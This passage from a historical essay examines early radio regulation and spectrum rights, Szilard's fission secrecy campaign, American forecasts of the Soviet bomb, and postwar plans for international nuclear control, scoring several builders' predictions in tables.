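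Hoover's 1922 speech had more effect in Britain. In it he warned of "frantic chaos" if ten million people tried to use radio as a private telephone. F. J. Brown, a Post Office official then in America, copied it down. Brown and Henry Norman, the MP who chaired the government's wireless sub-committee, presented the warning as a description of American broadcasting, and Norman wrote of "advertising chatter" as though it already filled the air. According to Prosser, the United States then had little or no radio advertising, and one magazine counted just over twenty stations that broadcast extensively. British officials used the exaggerated story to justify restricting licences and banning advertisements. The story was more accurate as a forecast, because America did have serious interference four years later.

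By the last conference, in November 1925, 578 stations shared 89 wavelengths, and at least 175 more applications were pending. The Department of Commerce's *Proceedings of the Fourth National Radio Conference* (1926) records Hoover telling the delegates, "It is a simple physical fact that we have no more channels." He praised the decisions to keep the airwaves publicly owned and not to follow foreign governments in taxing listeners.

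Hoover's legal authority was already weak. In 1923 an appeals court had ruled that he must license any applicant who met the terms of the 1912 law. Zenith, a Chicago manufacturer, then challenged the limits he had put in its licence. The company could broadcast only from ten to midnight on Thursdays, and only if General Electric did not want the time for its Denver station. Zenith broadcast at other hours and on a different wavelength, and the government prosecuted it.

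In April 1926, Judge James Wilkerson ruled for the company in *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation*. He held that Congress had written the regulations into the law itself and had "withheld from [the Secretary of Commerce] the power to prescribe additional regulations". He asked what standard Congress had given the Secretary for dividing time between Zenith and General Electric, if the Secretary had that power at all. The Attorney General's office soon reached the same conclusion. Broadcasters were now free to choose their own wavelengths, power and hours, and many did.

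In the Radio Act of February 1927, Congress created a Federal Radio Commission that could grant licences for up to three years where "public interest, convenience, or necessity" would be served, and could set each station's wavelength, power and hours. Under this standard the commission had to consider more than interference, but Congress did not specify what else, and left the courts to decide how much discretion the commission had. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took over these powers in 1934, along with the regulation of telephones and telegraphs. In 1943 the Supreme Court ruled that the standard gave the FCC broad discretion.

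### Coase's alternative

In 1959 the economist Ronald Coase argued that Congress had misunderstood the problem. Wavelengths are scarce, but so is land. If one person grows wheat on a field while another parks cars on it, they interfere with each other, as two stations do on one wavelength. The usual remedy is to let somebody own the field. Coase argued that the government could similarly define rights to use frequencies, auction them, and let the owners trade them.

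Suppose a station could earn an extra $10,000 a year by raising its power, but the interference would cost a neighbouring station $6,000 in lost listeners. If the neighbour owns the right to a clear signal, the two can agree on a price between those figures, and both gain. If the neighbour stood to lose $15,000, they would not reach a deal and the power would stay low. A commission that minimised interference would forbid the increase in both cases. Coase wrote that the aim should be "to maximize output" rather than to minimise interference.

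Coase did not assume that bargaining was free. Dallas Smythe, a former chief economist of the FCC, objected that markets would work only if competition in electronics were nearly perfect. Coase replied that regulation also costs money, wastes resources and can encourage monopoly, so the fair comparison is between two imperfect systems. Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2011), in *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*, give a similar answer to the engineers who say that radio waves spill over boundaries too unpredictably for anyone to own them. They reply that the spillover is just as unpredictable when a commission hands out the licences.

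Coase's account of the history was less secure. In November 1926, after the Zenith ruling, an Illinois court protected an established Chicago station against a newcomer on a nearby frequency, on the principle that the first user had acquired a right. Congress knew that private rights were emerging and acted quickly to rule them out. Thomas Hazlett, an economist who otherwise admires Coase's argument, thinks politicians wanted influence over broadcasters and the big stations wanted protection from new competitors. He also suspects Hoover let the confusion of 1926 grow to force Congress to act.

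In *Radio Regulation Revisited*, Moss and Fein (2003) offer a more charitable explanation, which is that many members of Congress feared that whoever could afford the frequencies would control political debate. They quote Luther Johnson, a Texas congressman, who pointed out in 1926 that opponents of a trust that bought every newspaper could start new ones, but could not start new radio stations if it bought the limited number available. Coase's comparison with land doesn't resolve this concern, because owning most of the wheat fields doesn't give a person control over what voters hear.

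But licensing did not prevent concentration. The Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts* reports that NBC and its rival CBS together controlled more than 85% of the country's night-time broadcasting power by the end of 1938. In 1941 the FCC issued the rules against restrictive network contracts that the Supreme Court upheld two years later. A cap on how many frequencies one owner could hold might have met Johnson's concern under either system.

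Governments eventually tried auctions. Leo Herzel, a law student, had suggested them in 1951, before Coase, but Congress rejected or ignored the idea for four decades. In the 1980s Congress had the FCC give away most mobile telephone licences by lottery, which drew nearly 400,000 applications. The first American auction began on 25 July 1994 and sold ten paging licences for $617 million in five days (Hazlett 1998, *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*). By the end of 2008 the FCC had held 73 auctions and raised $52.6 billion.

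Congress kept ordinary radio and television out of those first auctions, which therefore tested Coase's idea on pagers and telephones, where the fear of political control was weakest. Auctions also decide only who gets a licence, while Coase wanted owners to choose what to use their frequencies for as well. Regulators have allowed that for some mobile services but not generally. *Coase and WiFi* (2015), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argued that his reasoning supports leaving some frequencies unlicensed, as governments do for Wi-Fi.

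### Marks for Isaacs and Sarnoff

| Question | Isaacs | Sarnoff |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Partly right: he foresaw that stations would run short of money, but blamed a saturated market for sets | Right: he saw that programmes would become harder to provide once the novelty wore off, and that their funding was insecure |
| Pace | Not addressed: he gave no date for the fall in demand | Partly right: he foresaw a mass market, but gave no date and used a figure that proved far too low |
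| Control point | Partly right: Marconi's patents helped to force a single scheme, but lasting control came from Post Office licences | Partly right: he saw that nobody could cut off listeners who did not pay, but relied on a levy that RCA could not enforce |
| Institution | Right: the BBC began as the jointly owned company he described, and the single broadcaster outlived its first owners | Partly right: NBC resembled his national company, but it lived on advertising |
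| Agreement | Not addressed: he offered terms and applied pressure, but made no recorded forecast that the others would accept | Wrong: he expected the public to see an RCA company as something like a library, and critics saw a monopoly |

Isaacs and Sarnoff made their best predictions about costs, which they knew from the inside, and those predictions were discouraging. Isaacs told a room full of manufacturers that their sales would fall. Optimism is unlikely to explain that warning, although it also helped him sell a scheme that depended on his company's patents. Sarnoff's hopes for public goodwill do look optimistic, and they also suited RCA, which would have run the company.

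Isaacs predicted the institution more accurately than Sarnoff did, but probably not because he had more foresight. He made his proposal to an official who could refuse a licence to anyone who stayed out, and he had patents he could use to pressure the one firm that objected. Sarnoff wrote to a business partner in a country where hundreds of other people could start a station.

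## Nuclear fission, 1934–1949: secrecy and forecasts of the American monopoly

Isaacs and Sarnoff proposed rules for a kind of station that was already on the air, whereas Leo Szilard tried to control nuclear energy in 1934, more than four years before anyone discovered the reaction that would release it. Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for England, wanted physicists to keep their results secret. Most disliked the idea until 1940, when American physicists set up their own censorship system, which the government later took over. After Hiroshima, the value of secrecy depended on how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb. It tested one on 29 August 1949, earlier than most American forecasters had expected.

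### Chain reactions and the two routes to a bomb

A neutron, an uncharged particle, can split a uranium-235 nucleus when it strikes it. Each split, or fission, releases about 2.5 new neutrons on average. Some of these escape, and other atoms absorb some without splitting. Physicists use k for the average number of neutrons from each fission that go on to split another nucleus. If k is below one, the reaction dies out. At one it runs steadily, as in a power station, and above one it grows, with a single fission leading to kⁿ fissions n generations later. If k is 2, there are about 2.4 × 10²⁴ fissions in the 81st generation, roughly the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium-235.

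Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical, so separating them takes enormous factories. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts separation at about 60% of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme. The other route is to build a reactor, which turns some of the uranium-238 into plutonium. Plutonium also works in a bomb, and chemists can extract it from the uranium. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, because slow neutrons are better at splitting uranium-235. The practical choices were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was very scarce.

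### Szilard's patent

In September 1933 Szilard read in *The Times* that Ernest Rutherford, Britain's leading nuclear physicist, had dismissed the idea of putting atomic energy to practical use. Hargittai's *Leo Szilard* describes him thinking it over on a walk in London. Szilard reasoned that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever one struck it, the reaction would spread by itself. He applied for a patent in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep it secret, warning of explosives "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs".

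The patent did not describe fission, which nobody had yet recognised. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), that Szilard had "the germ of a good idea" mixed with many wrong ones, and that Szilard meant to start his search about fifteen elements away from uranium. Historians disagree about what the patent was for. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), treats it as an attempt to control how others used the idea. Wellerstein thinks Szilard never expected a patent to stop the Germans and wanted to persuade the British military to pay for research, which it declined to do.

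In 1935 Szilard suggested that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought his proposed chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions he had in mind at the time. Some also suspected him of wanting to make money. Szilard had predicted in writing that many people would think it too early to act until it was too late.

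### Joliot-Curie's refusal

When Szilard heard about fission in New York in January 1939, he saw that it might be the reaction he had been looking for. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down an unlikely danger and to Szilard meant assuming the danger was real.

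On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose team and Columbia's were the only ones then trying to detect neutrons from fission. His vague letter explained a cable he might send some weeks later if scientists in New York decided to withhold results. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, mentioning his own work on fission but not secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

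The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Within days Szilard and his friend Edward Teller persuaded Fermi to ask the journal to delay publication. On 31 March another friend, Victor Weisskopf, cabled Paris with a detailed plan. Physicists would submit papers as usual, so that the submission date would protect their claim to a discovery, but editors would delay printing. Manuscripts would circulate among laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised support, as did a rival group in Washington. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, agreed, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

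The French replied that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because an American news service had already reported neutrons from the Washington laboratory. Szilard explained that those neutrons were a harmless by-product. Joliot-Curie cabled back that he favoured publishing at once.

Weart reconstructs several reasons for the refusal from the team's later recollections. Joliot-Curie believed in open science. The team also needed money to develop nuclear power, which would be harder to get if somebody else published first. They doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact. As far as they knew, the plan came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia, and they might have taken it more seriously from Fermi or Bohr. They also thought bombs were much further off than power stations, because they pictured a bomb made of tons of natural uranium.

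*Nature* printed their next paper on 22 April. Its estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research followed in both countries. Secrecy could only have postponed this. Ord notes that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and J. Robert Oppenheimer had each thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another that winter. But measuring the number of neutrons was harder than thinking of the chain reaction, and only two laboratories were attempting it.

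### The censorship of 1940

Szilard next hoped that the American government would impose secrecy. With Albert Einstein's help, he had prompted it to set up a committee on uranium, but when he raised secrecy there in April 1940, an admiral only suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Szilard had already held back his own paper on reactor design and persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold his measurement of how few neutrons carbon absorbs, but he gave in after a senior colleague took Szilard's side. In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper that pointed to the plutonium route to a bomb, though Turner had not realised this. He too agreed to delay publication.

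In June the *Physical Review* published the discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. Two physicists at Berkeley had submitted it without seeing the connection with fission, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had just joined a committee of the National Academy of Sciences. On his own initiative he wrote to journal editors, proposing that they send him papers on fission before printing them. His reviewers would release the harmless papers and circulate the others privately, and the journals would eventually publish those with their original dates. Within a few weeks the scheme covered all American work on fission. Germany was overrunning France by then, and people who would have refused six months earlier agreed. When the Berkeley laboratory found plutonium that winter, it sent letters announcing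 the discovery to the *Physical Review*, which, according to Inference (2021), did not print the details until after the war.

According to Wellerstein, this voluntary system gradually grew into the military secrecy of the Manhattan Project. The people who built it expected it to be temporary, and even military planners thought most of it would end soon after the war.

### What the secrecy achieved

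Katja Grace studied Szilard's efforts in 2015 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that works on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *New report* summarises her conclusions. She credits Szilard with correctly predicting that a chain reaction was possible and could produce an enormously powerful bomb. His patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention. The campaign to withhold papers was more successful and probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events could have gone. This may have made little difference, because the German project fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons. *New report* says the effort largely ended with Joliot-Curie's refusal, but according to Weart, Szilard got the carbon and plutonium results withheld a year later.

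Weart thought that publishing Fermi's measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons might conceivably have changed the course of the war. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe made the same measurement and got 7.5 millibarns, give or take 1. (A millibarn is a tiny unit of area, and a nucleus that absorbs more neutrons presents a larger target.) A colleague had calculated that a reactor could not work above 7.8. The Germans gave up on graphite and never obtained enough heavy water. Fermi's unpublished figure was 3.0, which on Weart's view would have shown them their mistake.

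*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) makes this much less likely. Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in the German programme, had predicted 3.0 from theory in 1939. Fermi's matching result probably owed something to experimental error, since his group later measured 4.9. The main trouble with the German graphite was boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. Within months of Bothe's experiment, Wilhelm Hanle found about seven boron atoms per million. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew about the boron but judged purer carbon practically impossible to make. The Americans had an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania and the authority to take over a manufacturer's furnaces, and Fermi's number would not have given Germany either. Even with these advantages, the Americans' test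 pile in May 1942 reached a k of only 0.995, and they needed still purer graphite before a reactor worked that December.

Withholding Turner's paper did not keep the plutonium idea from Germany either. According to Ord, German physicists had worked it out by July 1940. The Soviets learned of it only in 1943, from spies, so the censorship may have delayed them by up to three years. But it also alerted Soviet scientists, who noticed that prominent American physicists had stopped appearing in the journals and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb.

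After the war, editing a single sentence could do similar damage. In August 1945 the American government published an official account of the project, partly to show scientists which facts they could now discuss. The first version mentioned reactor poisoning, a technical problem that the censors had meant to leave out, and the second version omitted it. Soviet readers compared the two line by line and learned that the problem mattered. Nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania started from the same account, worked out more for themselves and, Physics Today (2012) reports, had compiled a book by early 1946.

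### Forecasts of a Soviet bomb

Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects most of the American forecasts from the original records. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran the government's wartime research, gave theirs in a paper on postwar control, which the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control* summarises. A committee of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote the *Franck Report* (1945), which argued for international control as well as giving a forecast. General Leslie Groves directed the project, Oppenheimer ran its Los Alamos laboratory, and Arthur Compton ran its laboratory in Chicago. The last row is from the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948).

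| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Implied date | Against August 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | Autumn 1944 | Three or four years | 1947–48 | One to two years early |
| Franck committee | June 1945 | Three or four years to overcome the American lead, eight or ten to draw even | 1948–49 for the first step | Correct at the upper end |
| Groves | 28 September 1945 | Seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace | 1952–55 | Three to six years late |
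| Groves | 9 October 1945 | Five to twenty years | 1950–65 | One to sixteen years late |
| Szilard | 18 October 1945 | Six years | 1951 | Two years late |
| Groves | 29 November 1945 | Fifteen to twenty years if done in complete secrecy | 1960–65 | Eleven to sixteen years late |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | Five years | 1951 | About two years late |
| Oppenheimer | April 1948 | Not "for a long time to come" | None given | The test came sixteen months later |
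| Compton | May 1948 | At least four years, and perhaps not before 1970 | 1952 to after 1970 | Three to more than twenty years late |
| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 | 1950–53 | One to four years late |

Some of these comparisons depend on the starting date. Bush and Conant wrote before anyone had a bomb, and their estimate of three or four years would match the first Soviet test almost exactly if counted from Hiroshima. The Franck committee counted from the first demonstration of the weapon, but "overcome our present head start" only loosely describes a first test. Groves gave two versions of his September forecast. The faster one assumed a major effort and allowed three years for the science and five more for the industry.

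Forecasts did not improve as the first Soviet test approached. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that the agency began in 1946 with a range of 1950 to 1953, then moved towards the later date. On 24 August 1949, five days before the test, it again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Many of its analysts were physicists and engineers from the Manhattan Project's intelligence section.

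### Secret information and longer forecasts

Gordin finds that people with more access to secret information tended to forecast a longer monopoly and to be less accurate. Groves had the most access. He knew the closely guarded secret that an Anglo-American trust he had helped to create controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. He also knew what it had taken to build the factories, and had a low opinion of Soviet engineers.

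American industrialists encouraged Groves. In May 1945 a senior official of the chemical company DuPont told him that the Soviets would not "live long enough" to build a plutonium plant like the American one, according to Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*. But some executives who met Groves and other officials that June gave shorter estimates. DuPont's president said the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plutonium plant if they had the basic plans. The president of Westinghouse thought that with German help they could have one kind of uranium plant running in about three years. Groves's later forecasts were longer than either of these. In 1948 he wrote that the Soviets would have needed a decade even if the United States had sent them all its blueprints when Japan surrendered.

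In Gordin's explanation, Groves judged the Soviet economy as if it were operating under normal conditions. Stalin could force it to put a bomb ahead of civilian needs, and could strip factories from Eastern Europe. He also had spies inside the Manhattan Project. Groves knew more than anyone about the espionage but seems to have left it out of his forecasts.

Gordin thinks the physicists came closer partly by luck. They thought the main difficulty was the physics, which they knew Soviet colleagues could master. The real delays came from uranium and industry, as Groves had predicted, but Stalin's methods shortened them. Gordin also points out that forecasters seldom defined what they meant by having the bomb. It could mean a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile, so "five years" could stay the standard answer from 1945 to 1949 without anyone having to admit a mistake.

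The pattern has exceptions. Gordin's survey leaves out Bush and Conant, who had access to nearly everything and still gave one of the shortest forecasts. In September 1945 Bush warned President Truman that scientific espionage would help Russia profit from American work. The Franck committee also knew, at least in outline, that Western powers controlled the largest known uranium deposits. It argued that a country covering a fifth of the world's land was unlikely to lack large reserves, and that there were also old mines in Czechoslovakia. Knowing about the uranium did not have to lead to a long forecast, unless the forecaster made the mistake of treating the known deposits as if they were all the deposits.

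The CIA made that mistake despite having evidence to the contrary. In 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported shipments of 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made three to five tons a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium of that purity was making uranium metal, and Steury says it was enough for up to 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts calculated that a programme of this size would need more uranium than the Soviets had according to prewar geological surveys. They believed the surveys, although Soviet miners had been working new deposits in the Urals since at least 1946.

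The agency had few other sources. A contributor to the Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable* on Houghton's history of nuclear intelligence argues that the failure was due more to the difficulty of getting information out of Stalin's Soviet Union than to American contempt for Soviet science. That difficulty is a fair defence of the wide ranges, but it does not explain why the agency moved its most probable date later while the evidence pointed to an earlier one.

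### Marks on pace and secrecy

A forecast is rated "right" on pace if part of its range fell within about a year of the 1949 Soviet test and the range was narrow enough to plan by. It is rated "partly right" if it missed by about two years. The control point here is secrecy. The CIA is not rated because it did not build the bomb.

| Builder | Pace | Secrecy as a control point |
|---|---|---|
| Szilard | Partly right: two years late | Partly right: physicists could withhold results for a time, but German physicists found the plutonium route anyway |
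| Joliot-Curie | Wrong: he expected power stations long before bombs | Partly right: rivals did reach the same ideas, but the 1940 censorship showed that physicists could keep to a pact |
| Bush and Conant | Right: a year or so early | Right: they expected secrecy to gain only a few years, and Bush foresaw espionage |
| Franck committee | Right: its upper figure matched the test | Right: it said that neither secrecy nor control of ore would last |
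| Bethe and Seitz | Partly right: about two years late | Partly right: they said there was no essential secret, but the Soviets used stolen ones |
| Groves | Wrong: most of his dates were far too late, and his widest range was no use for planning | Partly right: the shortage of uranium he relied on did slow the Soviets, but spies got through his security |
| Compton and Oppenheimer | Wrong: both expected years more | Not addressed in these forecasts |

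In 1946, Time's *Science* column reviewed the book containing Bethe and Seitz's forecast. It reported their view that almost any industrial nation could start producing bombs in about five years without stealing anything. The Soviet test could not show whether they were right, because the Soviets had used a good deal of stolen information.

Groves's errors look like optimism, since he believed a long monopoly would bring the United States lasting military and diplomatic advantages. But most of the builders who predicted a short monopoly had a motive too. Bush, Conant, Szilard and the Franck committee all wanted international control, and their case was stronger if the monopoly was about to end. Oppenheimer is harder to fit into either group, because he had also supported international control but still expected the monopoly to last in 1948. He called his forecast "a bad guess" when a lawyer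 read it back to him at a hearing in 1954.

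## Nuclear fission, 1944–2026: plans for international control and the inspections that emerged

Many of the scientists who expected a short American monopoly wanted to use the time to place atomic energy under an international authority, an idea then known as international control. The most detailed plan, from March 1946, would have given a United Nations agency every uranium mine and every plant that could make material for a bomb. The group that drafted it first considered letting nations run their own plants under inspection, but unanimously concluded that this could not provide security. Governments later adopted roughly that system of national plants under inspection.

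### Proposals from 1944 and 1945

Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August. He urged both men to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin negotiating over its control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) summarises the memorandum he prepared for Roosevelt, which warned of an arms race and called for a complete exchange of information, but did not explain how anyone would check compliance or what would happen to existing weapons. In September, Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to keep the project secret and to have Bohr watched in case he leaked it.

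Vannevar Bush and James Conant wrote their memo on postwar control that same month. They suggested sharing scientific information with all countries, keeping manufacturing and military details secret, and setting up an international organisation for inspections. In November 1945 Bush arranged these ideas in stages. Scientists would gain access to basic research first, UN inspectors would follow, and the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. The order of the stages later caused a serious dispute, because each stage meant a greater sacrifice for one side than for the other.

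The *Franck Report*, written by scientists in Chicago in June 1945, offered two schemes for international control. In the first, agents of an international board would live at the mines and ration uranium ore, so that no nation had enough to produce bomb material on a large scale. This would also have ruled out nuclear power, though not the production of radioactive materials for medicine and research. The second scheme allowed unlimited mining but required exact bookkeeping on "each pound of uranium mined". The scientists saw that under this scheme a nation could legally build up a large stock of pure material, leave the agreement and quickly turn the stock into bombs.

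The committee thought that without an agreement, the United States could protect itself from a sudden attack only by dispersing its industry and the people of its large cities. It estimated that ten tons of atomic explosive could destroy at least 500 square miles. The country covered about three million square miles, so in theory the government could spread everything out until no 500-square-mile area was worth attacking. The committee admitted that the difficulties were staggering and said that dispersal would work only while bombs were scarce. By Zaidi and Dafoe's figures, there were more than 10,000 bombs by 1959.

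### The case against inspection

In January 1946 the State Department asked Dean Acheson, its Under Secretary, to chair a committee on atomic energy that included Bush, Conant and General Groves. The committee appointed five consultants, led by David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer was the only physicist among them. One consultant was an executive at Monsanto and another at General Electric, both of which had worked on the bomb project, and the fifth ran a telephone company. After just over seven weeks they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

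The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 started from the common idea that nations would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. But peaceful and military programmes use the same mines, the same separation plants and often the same reactors. Because the treaty would allow reactors that make plutonium, an inspector who found one would still have to find out what the government meant to do with the plutonium.

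Some of their objections were technical. A government could divert material at any stage between the mine and the bomb, so inspectors would have to cover every stage and every route. They would also have to know as much as the people they were inspecting. The consultants wrote that "one cannot look intelligently for a factory" that uses an unfamiliar principle, and that an agency doing no research of its own would soon fall behind.

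The consultants gave more weight to the human difficulties. They cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which separates uranium isotopes by pumping a gas through barriers, would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would be foreigners who questioned staff of every rank and kept track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. The consultants thought Americans would resent this as much as anyone. They also doubted that talented people would want such a job, and thought it might attract the type of man who had joined the prohibition squads.

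The consultants concluded that there was "no prospect of security" in a ban on atomic weapons that relied on inspection alone. Their main objection was that if nations could compete for uranium and build plants they could readily convert to making bombs, each would suspect the others of cheating. That suspicion would itself be a reason to start a secret programme. They still called inspection vital, and looked for a way to make it easier.

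### What the Authority would own

The consultants' solution depended on uranium because no other natural substance can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can be turned into bomb material, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process. The consultants also thought nobody would be able to reproduce the sun's reactions on earth in the foreseeable future, but the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, which uses such reactions, in November 1952. Hydrogen bombs need a fission bomb to set them off, so the mistake didn't affect the choice of uranium as the control point.

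The Acheson-Lilienthal Report (1946) called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems in making a bomb: getting the ore, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, and assembling the weapon.

| Activity | Classification | Who would carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium, and to a lesser extent thorium | Dangerous | The international authority |
| Separating uranium-235, and making and extracting plutonium | Dangerous | The international authority |
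| Research on atomic explosives | Dangerous | The international authority |
| Using radioactive tracers in science and medicine | Safe | Anyone |
| Running small research reactors on treated fuel | Safe | Nations and companies, under licence |
| Running power reactors on treated fuel | Safe, with some supervision | Nations and companies, under licence |

An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and would take over plants like those at Oak Ridge and Hanford. It would lease treated fuel to nations for safe reactors of their own. Making that fuel would generate about as much power as those reactors did, so the Authority would own roughly half of the world's nuclear power.

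International ownership would make cheating easier to recognise. If only the Authority could legally mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be a violation, and nobody would have to prove what its owner intended. The consultants called the opening of such a mine a "red light". They suggested that if the Authority had no right to enter a suspicious site, it might present its evidence to the International Court, which could then ask the government concerned to admit inspectors.

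A government could still send soldiers to seize an international plant on its territory, and the consultants did not think UN guards could stop it. They proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among nations. A seizure would be an unmistakable warning to the other nations, which would have similar facilities and could respond. But this would put dangerous plants in countries that had none, and the warning would be of limited use if other governments were unwilling to act on it.

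### Denaturing

The "safe" reactors depended on denaturing, which means mixing bomb material with another isotope of the same element to make it unusable in a weapon but still usable as fuel. Recovering the pure material would require a separation plant. The consultants wrote that no method then known could make an effective bomb from denatured material. They thought a nation that diverted the fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons from it.

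The Acheson–Lilienthal Report said that uranium and plutonium could be denatured, meaning mixed with isotopes that would make them hard to use in bombs. The report warned that technical advances could change this, but it still made denaturing sound more reassuring than it should have. On 9 April 1946 the State Department released a clarification from a panel of Manhattan Project scientists that included Oppenheimer. The panel said that denaturing could make a system of control more flexible but could not provide adequate safety by itself.

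Zaidi and Dafoe go further and say that denaturing is not technically possible. This is right in practice for plutonium, because weapon designers can use even the mixture of isotopes in ordinary spent fuel. Dilution does work for uranium. Most nuclear power stations use fuel that is less than 5% uranium-235 and cannot explode like a bomb. But a country can reverse the dilution with centrifuges, spinning machines that separate isotopes in much smaller plants than those of the 1940s.

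### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch, who was not a builder, changed the consultants' plan considerably. He left mining and refining to private industry. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources.

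Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought Baruch's demand about the veto was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the other governments could still choose whether to go to war, whatever the Security Council decided. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace agreed, and also objected to the survey. He said the Soviets had only two advantages in the negotiations, American ignorance of their progress and of their uranium. In his view, Baruch was asking them to give up both before he decided whether to continue negotiating, while the United States went on making bombs.

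The consultants had left this problem to negotiators because the order of the steps would not affect whether the finished system worked. Yet they also wrote that the order "may be decisive for the acceptability of the international controls". The division of labour was reasonable, but it meant that the most detailed plan of the period did not settle the question most likely to determine whether an agreement was reached.

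Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet plan on 19 June 1946, a few days after Baruch's. It would have banned atomic weapons and required their destruction within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. One UN committee would organise the exchange of information and another would monitor compliance. The United States would have had to disarm before any system of control had been shown to work. Historians think Moscow offered the plan mainly as propaganda and did not expect Washington to accept it. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet support.

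Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the plan failed for several reasons and that removing one would not have saved it. Stalin was committed to building his own bomb and opposed foreign inspectors. Many American officials valued their monopoly and expected it to last. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb. The two governments were already quarrelling over Europe and Iran, and American policy was confused. These causes were not equally strong. Zaidi and Dafoe themselves say that better policymaking would probably not have changed the result. Stalin's refusal would have been enough by itself to defeat the plan, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that historians have written much more about the American side than the Soviet.

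### The IAEA and the treaty of 1968

International control returned in a much weaker form. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that governments contribute uranium to an international agency that would promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. Its statute lets it hold and supply nuclear material, but in practice it mainly promotes nuclear technology and inspects nuclear facilities. Governments and private companies kept control of mines and power reactors.

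The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave the inspectors most of their present work. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had exploded a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA safeguards, which are accounting and inspections to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Members may run reactors and enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, though the consultants had wanted to take most of those activities away from nations. A member can withdraw with three months' notice.

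The accounting resembles the Franck committee's second scheme. Inspectors treat a plant like a bank account and work out how much material is missing:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships out 30 kg and ends with 108 kg, then 2 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen it, it may be stuck in the pipes, or the measurements may be wrong. Measurement errors matter most at large plants. At a plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, an uncertainty of 1% is 80 kg. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals and chemical samples.

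The IAEA sets a threshold for each material, roughly the amount that might be enough for one bomb. It also sets a target for how soon inspectors should notice that this much is missing.

| Material | Threshold | Target for detection |
|---|---|---|
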